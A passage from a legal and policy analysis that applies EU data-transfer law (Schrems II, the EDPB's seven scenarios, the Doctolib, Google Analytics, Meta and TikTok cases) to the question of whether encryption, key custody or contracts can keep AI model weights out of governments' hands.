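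The importer must tell the exporter, and where possible the people concerned, about any binding government demand for data, including who made it and on what legal basis. If a secrecy order prevents this, the importer must try to get the ban lifted and keep a record of its efforts. It also has a duty to tell the exporter when it can no longer comply with the clauses, and the Court of Justice held in 2020 that this duty applies even when the importer is banned from disclosing the demand. The importer can in effect say "stop sending us data" without saying why. It is uncertain whether an American court would allow such an obvious hint. Clause 14 offers a safer opportunity to warn the exporter, because it requires notice as soon as the importer has reason to believe that the law has changed for the worse, which may be long before any order arrives.

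Under Clause 15, the importer must review whether each demand is lawful, contest it if there are reasonable grounds, and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Secrecy doesn't prevent such a challenge, but it hides the case from the people it affects. Yahoo fought directives under the law that preceded Section 702 and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn for about five years that Yahoo was the company involved. A cloud provider could fight a demand for a developer's weights just as hard, and the developer might never find out.

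The importer must disclose the least that a reasonable reading of the demand allows. A company can keep this promise under a secrecy order, although nobody outside can check that it did. The promise is hard to apply to model weights. A company can disclose three emails out of a million, but a model is of little use without most of its weights, so an agency will want the whole file. The closest a developer can come is to offer an alternative, such as running the agency's tests on the developer's own servers.

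The regulators suggest that the importer certify that it has not deliberately built back doors into its systems, and that its national law does not require it to build any or to surrender encryption keys. If the importer cannot truthfully certify this at signing, the exporter learns of the risk. But a later secret order could make the statement false, and the importer may be unable to correct it. The regulators recognised this and advised that the contract provide for penalties or let the exporter terminate at short notice.

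A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret order. If the statement stops appearing, readers infer that an order has come. The European regulators suggest that the company publish a cryptographically signed message at least every 24 hours and that the exporter monitor it automatically. They also suggest requiring several people's signatures, or having someone outside the country's jurisdiction issue the message, so that the government cannot easily force the company to publish a false one.

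The discussion site Reddit, for example, stated in its January 2015 transparency report that it had never received a national security letter or a surveillance order of this kind. The next year's report omitted the statement, and Reddit's chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers could suspect that Reddit had since received such a demand, but they did not learn what the government had asked for or whether Reddit had complied.

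The legal position of warrant canaries is shaky. American companies can argue that the government may not compel them to lie, but the government does restrict what they may publish about secret orders, often to broad numerical ranges that start at zero. Australia makes it a crime to disclose whether a certain kind of warrant concerning journalists exists. A canary for model weights would also warn people only after the first order, when the government may already have the only copy it needs.

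The promise to suspend transfers is the strongest, because the exporter carries it out and is usually beyond the reach of the order. The exporter only needs to know that something is wrong, which is why the importer's duty to admit that it can't comply matters so much. After suspension, the importer should return or delete the data, but that doesn't recover what an agency has already copied.

People whose data the companies mishandled can claim compensation from the exporter or the importer, but they won't sue if secrecy keeps them from learning that a government accessed their data. The immunity in Section 702 may block a claim in American courts, though a European court could still hear one.

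### The law in December 2026

The judgment made the United States change its rules, which no contract could have done. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from abroad. The court sits within the executive branch and does not tell complainants whether they were under surveillance, only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. On 10 July 2023 the Commission relied on these changes to declare American data protection adequate again, under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

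Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the declaration. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* (2025) notes that the ruling concerned American protection at the time the Commission adopted the framework. The ruling therefore did not settle whether protection was still adequate in 2025. In *EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group noyb published his view that Latombe's challenge was "rather narrow" and that a broader review should succeed.

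Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out his four grounds. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent enough, and that a proper tribunal needs a firmer basis in law. He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or other authority, though the General Court had considered later review sufficient. Finally, he objects that the executive order lets the president secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect in bulk. This seems the most relevant ground for AI developers, since a government's published limits on its own use of a model would offer little reassurance if it could amend them in secret.

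The US Supreme Court added a further difficulty on 29 June 2026, when it held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework. Anu Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, pointed out in a letter to the European Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that the Commission's declaration explicitly relied on the FTC commissioners' protection from removal. She asked the Commission to assess the consequences.

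EU and US officials say the framework is safe. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes a European Commission official's view that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access. That view is reasonable, because the trade commission does not supervise the NSA. But if presidents may dismiss executive officials at will, the review court's judges may be vulnerable to dismissal too. As of 19 November 2026, the framework was in force with more than 3,700 participating organisations, Latombe's appeal was pending, and Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not yet filed it.

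Congress has let Section 702 lapse. The US Congress' *To amend the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 April to 12 June, and the House rejected another extension on 11 June. The surveillance continues because the special court had already renewed its approval. According to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), that approval remains valid after the statute expires. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives its end date as 17 March 2027.

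Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, while opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms first. Congress had not renewed the law as of 20 November. A European exporter cannot treat the lapse as a solution, because Clause 14 requires it to consider a country's practices as well as its laws.

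### Who could stop a transfer of weights?

The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses because a regulator outside the host state could stop the data transfers. But while a Commission declaration that a country's protection is adequate is in force, regulators can't block the transfers it covers because they think that country's surveillance law is inadequate. They can only take their doubts to a court. Still, the threat of a cut-off gave the United States a reason to negotiate, and a developer's security promise would be much stronger with a similar threat behind it.

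For an American developer facing its own government, no such regulator exists. The weights start in the United States, so they can reach an American agency without being exported, and a foreign authority has no exporter to give orders to. If the developer wants to put its weights in a data centre abroad, the US Commerce Department can use export controls to stop them leaving the country. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it abandoned the rule in May before companies had to comply. These powers can protect weights from a foreign host state, but the developer's own government controls them.

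European developers have more options, at least in theory. EU rules on goods with both civilian and military uses let a member state require an export licence, on public security grounds, for items not on the common list. France could probably use this power to stop a French company from storing secret weights on American servers. France would be doing this to protect itself, and a government that wanted the weights could use the same power to keep them within its reach.

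In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because it may be possible to extract some of the data. If a model's weights contain personal data, sending them from Europe to the United States is arguably a transfer like Facebook's, and a regulator could have a duty to stop it. This argument would protect only people whose personal data is in the training data. A developer could defeat it by making the model reliably anonymous, which would not stop a government from obtaining the weights.

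The EU's AI Office also has power over American developers because they want to sell in Europe. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale if its developer breaks the rules. The Commission could in theory decide that a model is not adequately secure if a foreign government can seize its weights. That would be a bold reading of a provision that seems to be about hackers, and restricting sales would deprive European customers of the model without recovering the weights. The threat of a restriction might still deter a seizure, since a developer could tell its government that it would lose the European market if it handed over the weights.

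Any such regulator would also have less time than the Irish one had. An order against Facebook can come years late and still protect the data its users create afterwards. But a single transfer hands over all of a model's weights, so an order issued after it can protect only later models.

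## The European regulators' seven scenarios: when encryption and pseudonymisation work

A company that cannot keep a state away from data by contract may still be able to make the data useless to the state. The Court of Justice left room for this in Schrems II by allowing exporters to add supplementary measures, but it did not name any. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of regulators that also suggested warrant canaries, gave examples in its *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools*. The final version, of 18 June 2021, has an annex with seven scenarios in which a European company sends personal data abroad. In five of them, the Board thinks encryption or a related technique can keep the data from the foreign government. In the other two, it could not think of any technique that would.

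The scenarios help in thinking about model weights because the regulators had to assume that whoever holds the data will obey its government, whereas AI developers' security frameworks mostly assume that the holder will resist it.

An exporter needs a supplementary measure only if the destination's law lets the authorities take more data than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and that law applies in practice to the transfer. European companies can currently send data to American firms in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework without consulting the annex, but they would need it again if the framework ended.

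### Five scenarios in which technique can help

The EDPB (2021) expects a state to get at data in one of two ways. It can tap the lines while the data travel, and either copy the traffic or insert itself between the parties and alter it. Alternatively, it can enter the recipient's building or order the company to find and produce the data. American companies subject to Section 702 must hand over what is in their "possession, custody or control", and the Board warns that this may include cryptographic keys.

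In the simplest scenario, a European company stores an encrypted backup with a foreign host that never needs to read the data. The company must encrypt the data before sending it and verify who the host is. The encryption must be strong enough to resist the host country's agencies, given their computing power, and the software must implement it correctly and have no known flaws. The company must also manage the keys reliably and either keep them itself or entrust them to somebody in the European Economic Area or in a country with essentially equivalent protection. If the host is then ordered to disclose the data, it can only hand over a file that nobody in its country can read.

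The encryption also has to last, because an agency can store an encrypted file until it can break the encryption, perhaps with a quantum computer. The Board accepts encryption only if reading the data by then would no longer violate anyone's rights.

An exporter pseudonymises data by removing whatever identifies people. A hospital might send a foreign laboratory patient records with codes in place of names, and keep the list that links codes to names. The Board requires that no patient can be singled out from the records without that list, and that the hospital keeps the list in Europe or an equivalent country, guards it, and has sole control over re-identification. The hospital must also check whether the foreign authorities could identify patients by combining the records with information they probably already have.

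This last check is the hardest to pass. Someone's profession, whereabouts or habits can identify them without a name. Logs of online activity are especially revealing, because the same authorities can order other online services to hand over their logs and match the two sets. The Board also recommends not relying only on a cryptographic formula to produce the codes, because anyone can reverse them if the formula's key leaks or the method fails. Codes assigned at random and kept in a table can't be reversed by calculation.

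Encryption in transit protects data from interception between sender and recipient. Both must use up-to-date protocols, agree on a trustworthy authority to vouch for each other's keys, and test the systems at both ends for flaws and back doors. If the connection isn't secure enough, they must also encrypt the content separately. Because the recipient decrypts the data on arrival, this measure is enough on its own only where the state can get the data solely by intercepting it in transit.

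In the protected recipient scenario, the destination country's law prevents the authorities from demanding the data, for example because the recipient is a doctor or lawyer with a duty of secrecy. The exemption must also cover keys and passwords. The recipient may not pass the data to anyone without the same protection, so a law firm that keeps readable client files with an ordinary cloud company doesn't qualify. This is the only one of the seven scenarios in which the Board allows the key to be held in the country it is worried about, and it can do so only because that country's law bars the authorities from demanding the key.

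Split processing divides the data among companies in different countries so that none of them can read its part. Cryptographers call the general technique secure multi-party computation. Suppose an exporter wants the total of two salaries, 40 and 60. It splits 40 into 13 and 27, and 60 into 85 and −25, choosing the pieces at random from a large range of numbers. One company gets 13 and 85 and returns 98. The other gets 27 and −25 and returns 2. The exporter adds the two answers to get 100, and neither company learns either salary. Multiplication is harder because the companies have to exchange masked messages at each step.

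The Board requires the method to protect the data against companies that actively cheat, as well as those that only look at what they receive. There must also be no evidence that the countries' authorities work together to reassemble the data, and no single government may have power over all the companies. Two subsidiaries of one American cloud provider, in Ireland and Singapore, would probably fail that last condition.

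In four of these scenarios, the state can seize data but cannot reach what it needs to make the data useful. In the protected recipient scenario, the state has agreed not to seize the data.

### Two scenarios without a solution

The other two scenarios describe much of what companies do with data abroad. One is cloud processing in the clear, where a provider has to read the data to do its job, such as running a customer database or giving technical support. The other is remote business access, where a foreign company, often in the same group, opens European data for its own work, such as a call centre looking up customers' accounts. The Board was "incapable of envisioning" an effective technical measure for either, assuming that the foreign country's law goes too far and applies in practice.

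If the importer can read the data, its government can order it to hand over a readable copy. The Board states that encrypting the data both in transit and on disk is not enough when the importer has the keys. It did not rule out technology that lets a provider do its work without seeing the data. Hardware makers now sell some technology of this kind, which a later section examines.

Businesses disliked this part of the 2020 draft. Comments published by the legal blog network LexBlog warned that readers could take the two scenarios as ruling out cloud computing and remote access altogether. They asked for a sliding scale of measures based on the kind of data and the likelihood that a government would want it. The Board's final version met part of the objection by confining both scenarios to transfers that the excessive law reaches in practice. The Board didn't change its assessment of the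 technical measures, and it was right not to, because the low likelihood of a government order may be a reason to accept the risk but doesn't make those measures more effective.

### Doctolib: a key in France

Two rulings from 2021 tested the rule about keys. France was booking Covid-19 vaccinations through three companies. One of them, Doctolib, stored its data with a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon's American cloud business. Patients' groups, doctors' unions and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the arrangement. The data were in France and Germany, and the contract provided for no transfer to the United States, but the challengers argued that American agencies could still reach the data through the parent company.

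In the Conseil d'État's *Association InterHop et autres* (2021), a judge hearing urgent applications accepted that this risk required examining American law as well as the contract, but refused on 12 March to suspend the arrangement. Doctolib encrypted the data through a trusted third party in France so that outsiders could not read them. Amazon's subsidiary had promised to contest any government demand that was too general or broke European rules. The data covered people's identity and appointments but not their medical reasons for priority, and Doctolib deleted them within three months of the appointment.

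The ruling supports the key rule less firmly than it seems to. In urgent proceedings, a judge can intervene only against a serious and manifestly illegal violation, and this judge found only that the protection was not "manifestly insufficient". The key was also just one of several reasons for that finding, and the judge did not say whether it would have been enough on its own.

The challengers disputed the encryption itself. One of them told Le Quotidien du Médecin (*Campagne de prise de RDV en ligne chez Doctolib*) that Doctolib encrypted the data in transit and at some point on the servers, but not throughout their life. This is plausible, since a booking service has to read an appointment to show or move it. If it did so on Amazon's machines, Doctolib's arrangement was closer to processing unencrypted data in the cloud than to storing an encrypted backup there, wherever the key was kept.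 The judge's reasons do not address this point.

### Google Analytics: a key in Google's hands

The Austrian data protection regulator, the DSB, took the stricter view on 22 December 2021. An Austrian website used Google Analytics, a tool that measures how visitors use a site. In August 2020 it sent Google, in the United States, one visitor's identification numbers, pages visited, browser details and IP address, the number that locates a device on the internet. The website's operator and Google had signed the standard contractual clauses two days earlier. The visitor complained with the help of noyb.

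Google pointed to extra safeguards. It examined every government demand carefully, told users about demands where the law allowed, and published statistics on them. The regulator gave little weight to the careful examination because the Court of Justice had objected to demands that were lawful in the United States.

Google also encrypted the data in transit and in storage, but it could read them itself. The regulator held that encryption could not be effective while Google had that access, and cited the Board's warning that an American order may extend to the encryption keys. It also rejected Google's argument that the data were pseudonymous. Pseudonyms are supposed to make people harder to pick out, but the identification numbers in Google Analytics exist to tell visitors apart, and Google could also link them to a visitor's Google account.

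noyb's *Austrian DSB* (2022) reported that this was the first decision on 101 similar complaints. The regulator found that the website operator had broken the transfer rules. It dismissed that part of the complaint against Google, because those rules bind the exporter, and the decision included no fine. Schrems concluded that European companies can't use American cloud services any more, which goes too far: the Board's own encrypted backup would pass even with an American host. According to Orrick's *The Austrian Data Protection Authority Ground-breaking Google Analytics Decision* (2022), the decision did not prohibit Google Analytics across the EU, since the regulator's authority generally ends at the Austrian border. But its reasoning applies wherever an American provider has to read the data.

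### Pseudonymisation after EDPS v SRB

The legal position of pseudonymised data has changed since then. If the foreign laboratory can't identify the patients, it is debatable whether it has received personal data. If it hasn't, the rules on transfers may not apply.

The leading case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their data. Their complaints went to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

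On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB could still identify the people the data came from, so it had to inform them before passing the data on, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, which had ruled for the SRB.

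Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data protection law, because the answer depends on who has the data. The Board had started from a stricter position. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* summarises its draft of January 2025, under which data remain personal if the controller (whoever decides what happens to the data) "or someone else" can link them back to a person. On 7 July 2026 the Board adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in which it accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. The Board took comments until 30 October, and the text is not yet final.

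LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) illustrates the new approach with clinical trials. A hospital sends coded patient data to the drug company that sponsors the trial. The data may be anonymous for the company if it has no access to the list linking codes to patients and no other realistic way to identify them, but they remain personal for the hospital. Cloud companies can't make the same argument. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), when a company only processes data on someone else's behalf, the test under the draft is whether the customer can identify people, and the customer usually can.

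It is unsettled whether the transfer rules still cover coded data that leave Europe. At an online event with 115 participants, some wanted the rules to apply to every such transfer, while others thought that crossing a border made no difference to whether a person is identifiable, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026). Several warned that a law could override a contractual ban on re-identifying people, the same problem as in Schrems II. The test may change again, because the EU is discussing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, as SKW Schwarz notes.

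Pseudonymisation protects against government access only if the government cannot identify the people in the data. A file can be anonymous to a laboratory but easy to decode for an agency that has phone records and can order the laboratory to hand the file over. In its 2021 scenario, the Board already asked exporters to consider what the agency knows. An exporter who relies on the SRB ruling to skip that step may comply with the law and still expose people's identities to the agency.

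Removing names sometimes does little to hide people's identities. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* discusses genomic data, where a relative's DNA can help identify someone even if no relative ever receives the dataset. The identifying information is in the genomic data itself, and removing it would ruin the data for research.

### The seven scenarios applied to weights

The table matches each of the Board's scenarios to the nearest of four situations: the weights are stored, they are in transit, a server is running them, or staff can open them from elsewhere. It separates the foreign state that has power over the host or the staff from the developer's home state, because the results differ.

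| Board's scenario | Nearest case for weights | Against the foreign state | Against the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup | Stored copy that nobody runs | Works if the keys stay out of that state's reach | Fails, because the developer has the keys |
| Pseudonymised data | Stored copy without the names of the model and developer | Fails, because the model works as before | Fails for the same reason |
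| Encrypted transit | Copy in transit between two sites | Works until the copy arrives | Stops tapping, but not an order to the sender |
| Protected recipient | Stored copy with a host whom the law shields from orders | Would work, but AI hosts generally have no such shield | Would work if the law shielded the developer too |
| Split processing | Weights that run in pieces in several countries | Might work, but very slowly | Fails if the developer has all the pieces |
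| Cloud processing in the clear | Weights that run on rented servers | Fails | Fails |
| Remote business access | Staff access from abroad | Fails if the staff can copy the file | Fails |

Encryption protects weights well while they are in transit or stored on a disk in a foreign country. But a developer earns its money from running the weights, and for that the scenarios offer only split processing. A large model performs an enormous number of multiplications for each word it writes, so companies that had to exchange messages for each batch of them would answer customers extremely slowly.

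Model weights are easier to protect than personal data when staff abroad need access. A call centre worker who looks up a customer sees the data that the rules protect, whereas an employee who sends questions to a model gets answers while the weights stay where they are. A developer can therefore let a foreign office use the model freely without giving anyone there permission to open the weights. A state that only wants to use the model could still order that office to share its account.

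Model weights also usually need protection for less time than some personal data. A medical record may be sensitive for a lifetime, so its encryption has to hold for decades. If an agency takes ten years to decrypt a model, that model will probably be far behind whatever the agency can then buy. A model with a dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, is an exception because it stays dangerous after better models appear.

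### A French model in Virginia

Suppose a French developer with secret weights rents servers in Virginia from an American cloud company to be near its American customers. It encrypts the weights in Paris and keeps the key on its own machine there. An agency that taps the transatlantic cable records only unreadable data. The cloud company then stores the encrypted file. If it receives an order for the file at this point, it can comply fully and the agency still cannot run the model. This arrangement meets all the Board's conditions for an encrypted backup, including a key kept in a European country.

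When a customer then asks the model a question, the machine in Virginia requests the key from Paris, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory, because the chips in ordinary servers cannot calculate with encrypted numbers. From then on, whoever controls the machine can copy the weights. The cloud company could read them from memory, or it could change the software that loads the model to save a second copy. The developer would see only the same key request it sees every time a server restarts.

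If the developer becomes suspicious, it can refuse to release the key again. The servers will then stop working at the next restart, and the data on the disks in Virginia will be useless. This is an advantage over leaving the key with the host, but it doesn't affect any copy somebody has already made.

The weights would also be exposed if the developer employed engineers in Virginia who could log in to Paris and open them. An order to one of those engineers could be used to obtain the master copy, and moving the key to France would have achieved nothing. The developer would have to limit such access to people outside the United States and make sure that no single login is enough to open the weights.

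The developer can avoid most of this by running the model in France and serving American customers from there. The delay is roughly a tenth of a second, which few people would notice in a chat. American agencies would then have no host in Virginia to approach, though they might still reach a French data centre owned by an American company, a problem familiar to Microsoft's European customers. The developer would also find it harder to get computing power in Europe and would lose customers who insist that their data stay in the United States.

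None of these choices affects France, because a French order would go to the company in Paris, which has the key, the original file and the people who know how to use them.

### Weights have no identity to hide

Pseudonymisation fails in the table because it hides whom data concern, which hardly matters for weights. A state that takes a model wants what the model can do, and removing the maker's name from the file does not change that. An agency could also easily recognise a famous model by asking it a few questions.

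A defender of the comparison can reply that pseudonymisation divides information and keeps the useful part at home. A developer could do the same by sending most of the weights abroad and keeping a few layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation, on its own servers, so that the foreign host has an incomplete model. This approach seems to have two weaknesses. Every word the model writes would require a trip to the developer's servers and back. And an agency with most of the model might be able to train replacements for the missing layers at a small part of the original cost, particularly if it could watch what went into them and what came out.

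The relative approach from the SRB case carries over better. The Court asked what a particular recipient could realistically do with the data, and the same question applies to a stolen model. A government without a large stock of AI chips gets less from a trillion-parameter file than one with its own data centres. But running a model costs so much less than training one that any government able to issue an effective order could probably rent the computing power it needs.

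### Who could hold the key?

All the scenarios in which the Board finds encryption effective, except the one with a protected recipient, need a trustworthy place for the key. The Board defines that place as the European Economic Area or a country with essentially equivalent protection. This suits its purpose, because EU law sets the standard. A key in France is therefore safe by definition, and the Board doesn't ask what French intelligence might do with it. There is no agreed list of safe countries for model weights, and a developer that fears its own government can't keep the key in the country where it is based.

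This is the most serious flaw in the analogy. The United States can order an American developer to decrypt the file, and however strong the encryption is, the developer knows how to undo it. Doctolib's key helped because it was in France and the orders people feared were American. If the French authorities had wanted the appointment data, they could have gone to the trusted third party or to Doctolib itself.

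One reply is that a developer may store its weights in several states besides its own, and the Board's rule protects stored weights from those states as it does stored data. An American developer that keeps encrypted copies in Britain, Japan and a Gulf state, and the keys in California, has one government to worry about instead of four. This is useful, but it does not answer the objection.

If a cloud company holds both the encrypted weights and the key, the government can serve an order on the cloud company, and the developer may never hear of it. If only the developer has the key, the government has to go to the developer, whose lawyers can read the order, ask a judge to narrow it or set it aside, and warn the board of directors if the order allows. So even a developer that cannot escape its own government's orders has a good reason not to leave its keys with Amazon or Microsoft. The advantage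 is greatest for stored copies, because once the model is running on the cloud company's ordinary servers, the government can again serve its order on the cloud company.

The developer could also give the key to an independent trustee abroad, who might refuse to hand it over. A foreign subsidiary probably would not work, because a court can often order a parent company to produce whatever its subsidiary holds. The developer had the weights in readable form throughout training, so it would have to destroy every other copy. It could not run the model without asking the trustee, and each time it did, the weights would be readable again in its own data centre. The trustee's government would also become a new host state. A later section covers schemes that try to fix these problems by dividing the key among several countries or sealing the running model inside special hardware.

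The trustee is a more practical idea for a model that nobody runs. A developer might decide that a finished model is too dangerous to release but still want to keep it for later research. It could encrypt the weights, give the key to a foreign institution and delete its own copies of the key and the unencrypted weights. If it did this before any order arrived, it would be hard to accuse the developer of obstruction. However, its government could object that the developer had put a strategic asset under foreign control, and might forbid the arrangement in advance.

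The protected recipient scenario suggests a legal safeguard that needs no cryptography. States sometimes bar themselves from demanding information from lawyers and doctors, and a legislature could protect model weights in a similar way, with exceptions that need a court's approval. The developer could then keep its own key. The legislature could later repeal the law, and a government might find a way around it in an emergency. But a repeal normally has to be public, so developers and their customers would at least learn that the protection had ended.

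## Meta, TikTok and the Swiss spreadsheet: judging the risk of state access

Encryption can't protect data that a foreign company has to read to do its work. A European exporter using such a company must therefore judge what that company's government could demand, and whether it would. The exporter records its reasoning in a transfer impact assessment, a duty that follows from Schrems II. AI developers have no such duty, but a developer that runs its model on rented servers abroad faces the same question. The Irish data protection regulator has fined Meta and TikTok more than €1.7 billion between them, mostly over transfers that the companies had assessed and thought safe.

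### The assessment step by step

The EDPB's recommendations set out six steps as well as the seven scenarios. Suppose a Danish shop hires a call centre in India to answer its customers.

1. Map the transfers. The shop finds out where its customers' data go, including to the call centre's subcontractors. If an employee in India opens a record on a Danish server, that counts as a transfer.
2. Identify the legal basis. The European Commission has not declared India's protection adequate, so the shop relies on the standard contractual clauses.
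3. Assess the law and practice of the destination. The shop examines whether anything there would stop the call centre from keeping its promises under the clauses.
4. Add supplementary measures if the clauses are not enough. If no measure works, the shop must not send the data.
5. Complete any formalities, such as consulting the regulator where the chosen measure requires it.
6. Repeat the assessment at suitable intervals, because laws and governments change.

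The third step involves most of the work. The shop has to consider whether Indian authorities could get the data from the call centre, with or without its knowledge, or from a telephone or internet company. It looks at the authorities' legal powers, money, staff and technical skill. It can limit its research to the rules that affect its own transfer, so a firm that exports hotel bookings need not study the law on medical records. It must keep the assessment and show it to the regulator on request.

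### What the Board changed in 2021

The Board's draft of November 2020 gave exporters little room to argue that a government demand for data was unlikely. If an American recipient fell under Section 702, the exporter could rely on the clauses only if technical measures made access "impossible or ineffective". Where a country had no published law on government access, the Board told exporters to use objective evidence and ignore "subjective" factors such as the likelihood of access.

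The final text of June 2021 gives more weight to what authorities do in practice. An exporter must stop the transfer or add safeguards if a country has good laws that its agencies ignore. But if a country's law is too broad and might cover the transfer, the exporter may now carry on without supplementary measures, provided it has "no reason to believe" that the authorities will apply the law to its data or to the importer.

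The exporter has to prove this in a detailed report, endorsed by its legal representative. The evidence must be relevant, objective, reliable and verifiable, and preferably public. The importer's record of government requests counts only if its national law allows it to talk about them. Even then, the absence of past requests must be supported by other evidence, such as court cases, reports by oversight bodies and the experience of similar companies. An exporter that passes this test must still encrypt the data in transit if agencies could tap the line without the importer's help.

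The exception lets an exporter show that a state does not apply a law to transfers like the exporter's. The Board did not say that an exporter may accept a law that the state applies only rarely, and most of the later argument about acceptable risk is about whether it may.

### Meta: a known law and inadequate safeguards

Meta could hardly have used the new exception. The documents Snowden leaked in 2013 named Facebook as one of the companies supplying data under PRISM, and Meta publishes the number of intelligence requests it receives, in broad ranges. In its assessment, Meta's Irish subsidiary instead concluded that American law and practice already protected data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, although the Court of Justice had found the opposite in July 2020. Meta argued that the Court had assessed the Privacy Shield declaration and that the evidence had since changed.

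As a fallback, Meta also pointed to its safeguards. It had signed the Commission's new clauses, encrypted data in transit, checked each government request, contested those it considered unlawful and published statistics. The Irish regulator decided in May 2023 that none of this dealt with the risks the Court had identified. The American parent could read the data and had to obey a valid directive, so the safeguards failed for the same reasons as Google's had in Austria.

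The regulator ordered Meta to suspend its transfers within five months and to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, European data already in the United States within six. It had not wanted to impose a fine as well because it thought one would be disproportionate. Four other European regulators objected, and the Board overruled the Irish regulator in a binding decision, finding that Meta had acted with at least the highest degree of negligence. This led to the €1.2 billion fine, which The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025) lists as the largest the Irish regulator had imposed.

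The order did not interrupt the transfers because the Commission declared American data protection adequate again in July 2023, before the deadline, giving Meta a new legal basis. Meta appealed to the Irish High Court and asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. An Irish data protection fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported in September that companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in such fines, so Meta had paid little or none of its fine.

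### TikTok: an inadequate assessment

TikTok's European users deal with an Irish company that belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance. In September 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) began an inquiry into transfers of these users' data to China. TikTok said during the inquiry that it stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and that ByteDance staff in China could access it only remotely. The inquiry covered this remote access between July 2020 and May 2023.

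In its assessment, TikTok acknowledged that China's data protection was not essentially equivalent to the EU's, partly because of Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence. But it argued that these laws did not matter for its transfers because, under a principle of territoriality, Chinese authorities could not lawfully compel anyone to provide data stored outside China. If that was right, engineers in Beijing could work on European data without exposing it to the Chinese state.

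It also listed its safeguards. The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025) discusses its encryption, network security, controls on who could access the systems, agreements within the group, and internal rules for handling law enforcement requests. TikTok was also spending heavily on Project Clover, a programme to store European data in Europe and restrict access to it.

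The regulator rejected TikTok's version of the territorial argument. When an employee in China opens a record, a computer in China processes it, wherever the original is stored. TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice treated data accessed this way, so it could not know which safeguards it needed or whether the ones it had were enough. On 30 April 2025 the regulator fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers. It added €45 million because the privacy policy had not named China as a destination or explained the remote access. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and gave it six months to comply.

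The assessment was also wrong about where the data were. According to the Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok discovered in February 2025 that servers in China had stored some European data, contrary to what it had told the inquiry throughout. It informed the regulator in April and said that it had since deleted the data. In July the regulator opened a second inquiry, into the storage. An assessment of what a state can seize is of little use if the company doesn't know where its copies are.

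TikTok appealed on 11 grounds. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, an appeal in Ireland automatically suspends the duty to pay a fine but not an order to stop transfers, so TikTok had to request a stay of the order separately. The High Court granted it in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and TikTok's losses from a suspension nearly impossible to quantify. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the Supreme Court left the stay in place in April 2026.

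On 3 June the High Court ruled on most of TikTok's appeal and upheld both findings of infringement (Mulcahy, 2026, *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*). Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data are safe. The judge thought this unworkable. A company must assess the risk adequately, and a regulator may examine whether the assessment proves what the company says it proves. The regulator doesn't have to investigate the foreign law itself, because a gap in the company's reasoning is enough for an infringement.

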